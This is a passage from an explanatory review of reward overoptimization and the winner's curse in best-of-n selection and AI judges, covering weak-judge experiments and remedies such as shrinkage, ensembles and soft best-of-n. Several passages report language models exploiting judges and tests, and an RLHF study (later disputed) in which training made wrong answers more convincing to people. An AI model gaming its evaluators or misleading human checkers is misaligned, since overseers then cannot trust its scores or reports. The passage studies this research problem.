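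This result refutes the idea that a learner can't surpass a judge that is worse at the task, and Kenton and colleagues' learner also surpassed its judge. The result is weaker evidence on whether the gap does harm. Checking an integral only requires differentiating the answer, which is much easier than finding it, so GPT-4o may have been a strong judge despite being a weaker solver. The qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four problems. In another run, a different Qwen model judged its own answers and levelled off at 43%, but the two runs differ in both learner and judge, so comparing them can't isolate the judge's effect. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether the ability to exploit judges grows faster than the ability to detect exploitation.

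### Changing only the learner

The accounts disagree about what happens when a stronger learner faces the same evaluator. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using software tests as the evaluator. Coding agents built 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature alone, but the researchers withheld tests that combined those features. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results.

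That is the opposite of what the capability-gap account predicts, but the measure favours strong models. If every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the measured gap is just the share of hidden tests it fails, and models that program better fail fewer. A model that could not make the features work together would show a large gap without exploiting anything, though the researchers also found deliberate exploits. Test coverage seems to matter more. For every tenfold increase in program size, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points, because the number of possible interactions between features grows faster than the number of single-feature tests. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

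Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen models of three sizes on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini, the training judge, scored answers against lists of criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, was the gold evaluator. In this table, the fall is the peak gold score minus the average gold score over steps 400 to 600. The difference is the training judge's score minus the gold score over those same steps. Both are in points.

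| Learner | Medical: fall from peak | Medical: difference | Science: fall from peak | Science: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3.5 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 48.1 |
| 4B | 4.7 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| 8B | 3.0 | 40.3 | 17.1 | 37.2 |

The difference between the two judges shrinks as the learner grows, as in *SpecBench*, but Yang and colleagues warn against interpreting its size because the judges may differ in strictness. The fall from the peak, which measures actual harm from further training, is largest for the middle size on both subjects, which suggests no steady effect of learner size. Gao and colleagues likewise found almost the same overoptimization with two sizes of policy, even with an evaluator far smaller than either.

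None of these studies clearly supports a large β. But tests on three or four learners of similar design could easily miss an effect that appears only above some level of skill.

### People as judges

The best-known claim that training makes answers harder to judge is about human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model became no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of its wrong answers. Their false positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

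In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that major bugs in the code had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They add in a blog post of the same title that they do not dispute the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

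Even without the bugs, the experiment would not have tested whether the capability gap matters. It compared the same model before and after training, which could show that training for approval makes mistakes more convincing. Testing whether a wider gap makes this worse would require comparing a weaker model with a stronger one.

### What a clean experiment needs

A clean test would train every learner against every judge. Some judges should be clearly worse than the learner at both solving the problems and spotting mistakes, a case that Wang's pairings barely cover. The judges should also come from at least two model families, each at several sizes. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Wang's plateaus ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo, so if family changes along with size, differences between families could hide an effect of size or look like one.

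The researchers would also need to measure the judge's skill on the same answers for every pairing. Wang instead measured AUC on each learner's own answers, and the Qwen 3B judge scored 0.844 on the smaller learner's answers and 0.808 on the larger learner's. If a stronger learner's mistakes are more convincing, they lower the judge's AUC, so AUC already includes part of the effect that the capability-gap account predicts. In that case, a correlation between AUC and damage can't show that the learner's skill is irrelevant.

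Experiments should measure damage as a fall in true quality or a rise in the false positive rate, because acceptance minus accuracy shrinks automatically as the learner improves. Each learner also needs a training run that rewards correct answers, to show what the recipe can teach it. The comparison should hold at equal KL divergence as well as at equal numbers of steps, in case one learner changes faster. Wang's first planned comparison held at equal KL divergence where the data allowed the check. The pairing with the larger lead reached h = 0.3 at 5 to 7 nats, and the other at 14 to 16.

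Repeated runs matter because chance can decide whether exploitation happens. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* ran its self-judging experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same learner, judge and recipe each time. Acceptance rose sharply in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

The number of pairings also limits precision. The standard error of a correlation is roughly 1/√(N − 3) for N independent pairings, so it is 0.33 with 12 pairings, and halving it takes 39. Crossing five learners with eight judges would give 40 pairings, or 160 training runs at four runs each, compared with Wang's 42. Pairings that share a learner or a judge are not independent, so more than 39 would be needed.

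## What reduces the curse, and what does each remedy cost?

Developers who select by score may want to report the winner's quality accurately, so that nobody expects 8.7 and gets 7.4. They may also want to choose a better winner. A remedy can achieve either aim without the other. Suppose an evaluator gave every answer to a prompt the same score, equal to the average quality of the model's answers to that prompt. Its scores would not be inflated, but selecting by them would be the same as choosing at random.

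### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction in *The optimizer's curse*. The decision maker starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the options' true values before seeing any estimates. Combining the prior with an option's estimate gives the option's *posterior mean*, its expected true value. The decision maker picks the option with the highest posterior mean and reports that mean instead of the raw estimate.

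For answers to one prompt, the natural prior is the distribution of quality under the base policy. The posterior mean quality of an answer that scores u is E[V | U = u]. In the Gaussian model, this is the shrinkage formula that lowered the bond answer's score from 8.7 to 7.8.

This corrected score has no inflation under best-of-n, whatever the distributions. Let S = E[V | U] be the corrected score.

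1. The candidates are independent draws, so once we know the winner's own score, the other scores add no information about its quality.
2. The winner's expected quality given all n scores is therefore its own corrected score, S_w.
3. Averaging over draws of candidates gives E[V_w] = E[S_w].

Choosing by the corrected score S also prevents overoptimization under best-of-n, because the winner's expected quality equals the expected maximum of the n corrected scores, and adding candidates cannot lower that maximum.

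The correction has to be right for each prompt, not just on average across prompts. In an earlier example, pooling the prompts gave a reliability of 0.71, but reliability within each prompt was only 0.2. A developer who used the pooled figure would shrink the best-of-16 winner's lead from 3.95 to 2.82, but the real lead is 0.79.

You can't tell from the scores alone how much to shrink them, because a variance of 5 could be mostly quality or mostly error. Someone has to judge the true quality of a sample of answers. If the reliability within prompts is 0.2, accurately judging 100 answers, five for each of 20 prompts, would estimate it with a typical error of about 0.045. The corrected lead of the best-of-16 winner would then be off by about 0.18. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's article, notes that the guarantee fails if the prior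 is wrong.

A straight-line correction can fail badly when the errors are not Gaussian. The evaluator in the earlier example overrates one output in 1,000, giving it a score of 5 when its quality is −2. A line fitted to a large random sample would lower that score only to 4.8. The correct value of E[V | U = 5] is −2, and a developer who knew this could choose from 1,000 candidates and get an expected quality of 3.24 instead of −0.07. But learning it requires judging outputs that score 5, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain none. Finding them among the winners of best-of-1,000 takes far fewer judgments, since 63% of those winners are overrated outputs.

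A weak supervisor can't supply these judgements if its errors are the problem. The correction also applies only to the policy that produced the sample. If training changes the average quality at a given score, the developer needs new judgements.

### Rescoring with a different evaluator

A developer can discard the winning score, rather than correct it, and have a second evaluator score the winner. As in double Q-learning, the new score is right on average if the second evaluator's errors average zero and are independent of the first evaluator's scores. Hu and Tang's check on unused questions works the same way.

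Evaluator B doesn't have to score individual outputs accurately to estimate the winners' mean quality. If its errors have a standard deviation of 2, averaging its scores over 400 winners gives an estimate with a typical error of about 0.1. Even a weak supervisor could therefore do this well, provided its errors were independent of which outputs were selected and averaged zero.

Independence is hard to achieve with learned evaluators. Two reward models trained on similar preferences may both learn that people favour long answers, even if they never see the same example. In the Gaussian model, if the errors of A and B have equal variance and a correlation of r, the inflation in B's score for the winner is r times the inflation in A's. With 16 candidates and an error standard deviation of 1, A's inflation is 1.25. B's is 0.62 if r is 0.5, and 1.12 if r is 0.9.

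The correlation between the evaluators' scores can't show whether B's score for the winner is inflated. Suppose both sets of scores have a variance of 2 and correlate at 0.75. If quality has a variance of 1.5 and the evaluators' errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.5, B's score for the winner isn't inflated. If quality has a variance of 1 and the errors each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, B's score is inflated. The scores look identical in both cases, so only judgements of true quality can distinguish them.

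Reserving B for reporting also reduces the quality gain from selection. If A and B have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 16 by their average score gives a quality gain of 1.44, compared with 1.25 for A alone. But the chosen output's average score would then be inflated by 0.72, so the developer would need a third evaluator to report the result.

### Why accuracy checks and sample splitting can fail

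Researchers in other fields often check a choice by splitting their data, training one model to make the choice and a separate model to estimate how good it was. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the reported benefit can be entirely false even when both models are accurate on ordinary data.

Their simplest example has no noise. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data on random doses in this range fits a line through the origin. The line's mean squared error is only about 0.003, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 0.995 at a dose of 1, where the real benefit is 0. A second model of the same form, trained on a separate sample, would give the same line, so comparing the two would not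 reveal the error.

A model flexible enough to represent the truth can fail too. In another example, a personal trait affects refugees' chances of employment equally in two cities, but almost all the data come from one of them, so they can't show whether the trait matters in both cities or only in that one. Ridge regression, which keeps a model's coefficients small, splits the effect between the two explanations in almost the same way on every sample. The fitted model then predicts a benefit from matching people to cities when there is none.

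Bastani and colleagues also simulated a refugee resettlement programme with 43 locations, modelled on real American data, in which no assignment of refugees could improve overall employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 more, and repeated this 250 times. The models' own estimates showed large gains, around 60% in the headline result, although the true gain was always zero. Published studies of refugee matching, which used the same kind of estimate, had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

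The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can't distinguish a real gain from a false one, so the published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, the team behind one of the refugee studies produced new estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions. Evaluating decisions with a model's predictions is common elsewhere. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 estimated the benefit with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model that had made the decisions.

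An unbiased alternative is to look only at refugees who happened to go where the new method would have sent them, and weight their outcomes according to how likely that was. This estimate is very noisy because it uses so few refugees, only about 23 of the 1,000 if all 43 locations were equally likely.

A language model's answers are easier to check than refugee placements, because an expert can read the answer that best-of-n chose, while nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city. In the Gaussian model with an error standard deviation of 1, a developer with accurate judgements of 100 chosen answers could estimate the average inflation to within about 0.1. Training a second reward model on the other half of the preference data might cost less, but that model could repeat the first one's error.

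### When a correction changes the winner

If every answer to a prompt has the same reliability, shrinkage multiplies every lead by the same ρ. This improves the reported score of the selected answer, but the ranking stays the same, so the same answer is selected.

When some answers are harder to judge than others, shrinkage can reverse the ranking. Suppose quality has a standard normal prior. One answer scores 2.0 with an error standard deviation of 2, and another scores 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The noisier score shrinks to 2.0/(1 + 4) = 0.4 and the more precise one to 1.5/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice.

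This adjustment can help even with two candidates. Suppose a developer repeatedly chooses between two answers, one scored with an error standard deviation of 2 and the other with 0.5. Choosing by raw score gives an average quality of 0.32, while the winning score averages 1.00. Choosing by corrected score raises the average quality to 0.40, and the winning corrected score also averages 0.40.

The developer now needs to know the size of the error for each answer. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a paper on analyzing experiments, gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, partly because Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the choice of prior after selection. A language model judge can estimate its random error by scoring the same answer several times, but if it makes the same mistake every time, the scores will agree and the error will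 look small. In the example, a supervisor that estimated its error standard deviation as 0.5 for both answers would shrink 2.0 only to 1.6 and choose the wrong one.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty from how unusual an answer is. They take the reward model's internal representation of each answer, a long list of numbers, and train a small network to predict it. The training answers are ones that the language model typically writes, and nobody has to label them. The network predicts well for familiar answers and worse for unfamiliar ones, so its squared error serves as a penalty:

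corrected score = U − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is *pessimistic*, meaning that it assumes the worst about answers it knows little about. Researchers had previously used similar prediction errors for the opposite purpose, to reward reinforcement learning agents for exploring unfamiliar situations.

The researchers drew up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the penalty on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested it on those, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell in this table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

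| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduces the harm from a large n. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with n, but their own averages fall 1.5 points from the peak.

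In the bottom row, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better than the combination on two of the three datasets, and almost as well on GSM8K. Typicality was therefore a better guide to correctness on these tasks than this reward model, which may explain part of the combination's success. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer had also ignored the required format, which typical answers usually follow.

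The penalty adds a modest amount of computation, about as much as scoring the answer. Choosing λ is harder, because it affects accuracy and a developer needs correct answers to measure that effect. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 on the penalty and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The method also depends on the internal features of a trained reward model. With features from a random network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

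The penalty on unfamiliar answers assumes that the evaluator is least reliable on them, so it won't remove an error on a common feature, such as bullet points that appear in a quarter of answers. A weak supervisor could compute the penalty without knowing the size of its own errors. But if a strong learner often makes the same convincing mistake, the penalty will miss it because it is familiar. The penalty may also lower the score of an unusually good solution because it is unfamiliar.

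Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method, whose worst-case guarantee was described earlier, penalizes all movement away from the base policy. Yu and colleagues describe it as a form of best-of-n with a penalty on *chi-squared divergence*. Selection multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, and the divergence is the average of that factor squared, minus one. The same average appears in the Cauchy–Schwarz limit on the winner's error. Maximizing expected score minus this penalty makes the factor proportional to U − c for answers whose score U is above some threshold c, and zero for the rest. Above the threshold, the weights therefore grow linearly with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes them grow exponentially.

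With the evaluator that overrates one output in 1,000, these straight-line weights give a peak average quality of about 1.8, at c = 1.4. Exponential weights reach only 0.75, and best-of-n with the best n reaches 2.1. The experiments showed a similar pattern. According to Yu and colleagues, the pessimistic method kept accuracy from falling as n grew, but struggled to beat best-of-n with the best n. The right penalty strength depends on the evaluator's typical error and on how rarely the base policy writes the best answers. A weak supervisor alone can't measure either.

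### Drawing fewer candidates

If too many candidates make the winner worse, a developer can stop at the best n. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm called HedgeTune to find it. The developer collects answers with both the evaluator's scores and true quality, and converts each score to its percentile p. With g(p) as the average quality at percentile p, as before, the derivative of the winner's expected quality with respect to n is

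∫ g(p) × pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + n ln p) dp.

HedgeTune finds the n at which this is zero. It doesn't need access to the language model's probabilities, and it adds no computation after a one-time calibration. It relies on the theorem that quality changes direction at most once as n grows. If quality changes direction more than once with a particular evaluator, the algorithm could choose an n at a smaller peak, or even at a low point.

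The calibration sample also has to include outputs that fool the evaluator. If a random sample missed them in the one-in-1,000 example, the estimated quality would keep rising with n. HedgeTune would then return the largest n the developer's budget allowed, although the best n is about 80.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model or a compute-intensive reward model to provide the true quality scores. This suits a developer who wants to run a lightweight evaluator every day and can use a better one once. It doesn't help when the supervisor is already the best judge available.

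### Choosing less strictly

Another option is to draw many candidates but not always take the one with the highest score. *Soft best-of-n*, which Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses candidate i with probability proportional to e^(bUᵢ), where Uᵢ is the candidate's score. At b = 0, it picks a candidate at random, and as b grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three answers score 8.7, 8.5 and 7.0, it chooses them 50%, 41% and 9% of the time at b = 1, and 73%, 27% and almost 0% of the time at b = 5.

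Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores are percentiles between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base policy is at most

ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−b))).

This never exceeds b, so b limits the optimization pressure no matter how many candidates the developer draws. A KL penalty has a similar effect in training, although it can fail when scores are heavy-tailed.

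Using percentiles instead of raw scores can matter more than softening the choice. With very many candidates, soft best-of-n approaches the ideal policy for the same b. With raw scores from the evaluator that overrates one output in 1,000, its average quality peaks at only 0.75. Percentiles raise that peak to about 2.1, near b = 80, because an overrated output gets no extra weight for scoring far above the rest. Ordinary best-of-80 does at least as well and draws far fewer answers.

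Khalaf and colleagues compared soft best-of-n with ordinary best-of-n on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They defined true quality to match the reward model's score except at the top of the scale, where it fell as the score rose. When this affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best b gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates upward. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences, reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs. When ordinary best-of-n overoptimized, soft best-of-n could hold quality at its peak. But ordinary best-of-n also reached a peak with a well-chosen n, so the main benefit of soft best-of-n is protection from drawing too many candidates.

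Aminian and colleagues tested how the evaluator's accuracy affects which reply is chosen. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, either a strong or a weak reward model chose among up to n = 256 replies, and a language model judged how harmless the chosen replies were. With the weak reward model, harmlessness fell at large n, and softening the choice reduced the fall, although all the scores stayed within a few hundredths of 0.50. When the evaluator is good, softening can make the result worse because it sometimes rejects the best answer. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n therefore has the better guarantee when the evaluator makes no errors.

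Choosing b, like choosing n, requires the developer to know roughly how inaccurate the evaluator is. A weak supervisor that overestimates its own accuracy would lead the developer to choose too large a value.

### Keeping only common answers

*Majority voting* draws many solutions and returns the most common final answer, without an evaluator. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines it with best-of-n. The method groups solutions by final answer, discards answers whose share of the samples is below a threshold α, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains.

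The probability threshold limits how much the evaluator can overrate the winner. Let e be the evaluator's root-mean-square error under the base policy. If an answer has probability α and the evaluator's error on it is Δ, that answer contributes αΔ² to the mean squared error, so αΔ² ≤ e² and Δ ≤ e/√α. With e = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.04, no answer at or above the threshold can have an error larger than 0.25. A rare answer could have a much larger error without raising e noticeably.

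Di and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall in true quality is at most the evaluator's error on the correct answer plus a multiple of √(C × e²), where C is one divided by the correct answer's probability under the base policy. This limit doesn't grow with n, and they also prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the guarantee requires at least 16C × ln(C/e²) samples, which is about 22,000 when C = 100 and e = 0.01.

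In practice, the method worked with far fewer samples. The experiments used two Qwen models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model on school mathematics, harder mathematics and competition problems (AIME 2024). On the competition problems, with the 4-billion-parameter model, best-of-n tended to get worse as n grew from 100 to 2,000, while majority voting's performance stayed low. Best-of-Majority beat both from 200 samples upward and did not fall significantly. In some other settings, it only matched best-of-n.

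Each answer's reward was the average over all the solutions that reached it. Rare answers are harder to judge because an average over two solutions is noisier than one over 200. A frequency threshold therefore acts partly like the correction for unequal noise, but it discards uncertain answers instead of shrinking their scores.

A weak supervisor can use this method without knowing anything about its errors on individual answers, because the learner supplies the frequencies. But the learner must give the correct answer often enough to pass the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, the method would usually discard an answer that the learner reaches once in 500 attempts, even if the evaluator recognized it as correct. The method also keeps any mistake that the learner makes often. And it needs answers that a program can group, such as solutions to an equation, whereas two good essays on bond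 prices would almost never match.

### Combining several evaluators

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several evaluators. The developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the evaluators disagree. Coste and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help mitigate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

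An ensemble can only reduce errors that its members don't share. Suppose five evaluators each have an error variance of 1, half of it common to all five. Their average score has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. For the best of 16 candidates, averaging raises the quality gain from 1.25 to 1.40 and cuts the inflation from 1.25 to 0.84. With unlimited evaluators of this kind, the quality gain would be only 1.44 and the inflation would still be 0.72.

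Five evaluators also take five times as much computation to run, and each must be trained. With the same number of evaluations, a single evaluator could score 80 candidates. In the Gaussian model, this gives a larger quality gain, 1.72, but also an inflation of 1.72. An ensemble is therefore more attractive when generating answers takes a lot of computation, or when the developer needs scores that people can trust.

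The benefit can be much larger when the members make different rare mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each overrate one output in 1,000, independently of each other. Then both overrate only one output in a million. If the developer uses the lower of the two scores, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected quality of about 3.2, compared with −0.07 for one evaluator. If both evaluators overrate the same outputs, taking the lower score has no effect.

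A later simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows how easily related models share errors. For each type of model, they trained 250 copies on random resamples of the same data and used them to re-evaluate an assignment of refugees. With a simple regression model, the resampled models predicted a false gain at least as large as the original model's. The false gain was smaller but still large with a more flexible method. It mostly disappeared with a third type, but returned in other versions of the simulation.

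Disagreement among an ensemble's members is evidence of uncertainty, but their agreement isn't evidence that they are right, because weak supervisors may all confidently accept a wrong solution if none of them can follow the step where it fails. Using judges from different model families might help, as might giving some of them tools, such as a program that checks calculations. Retraining the evaluators on the current model's answers can correct errors they share, but only if the new labels come from someone who doesn't make the same errors.
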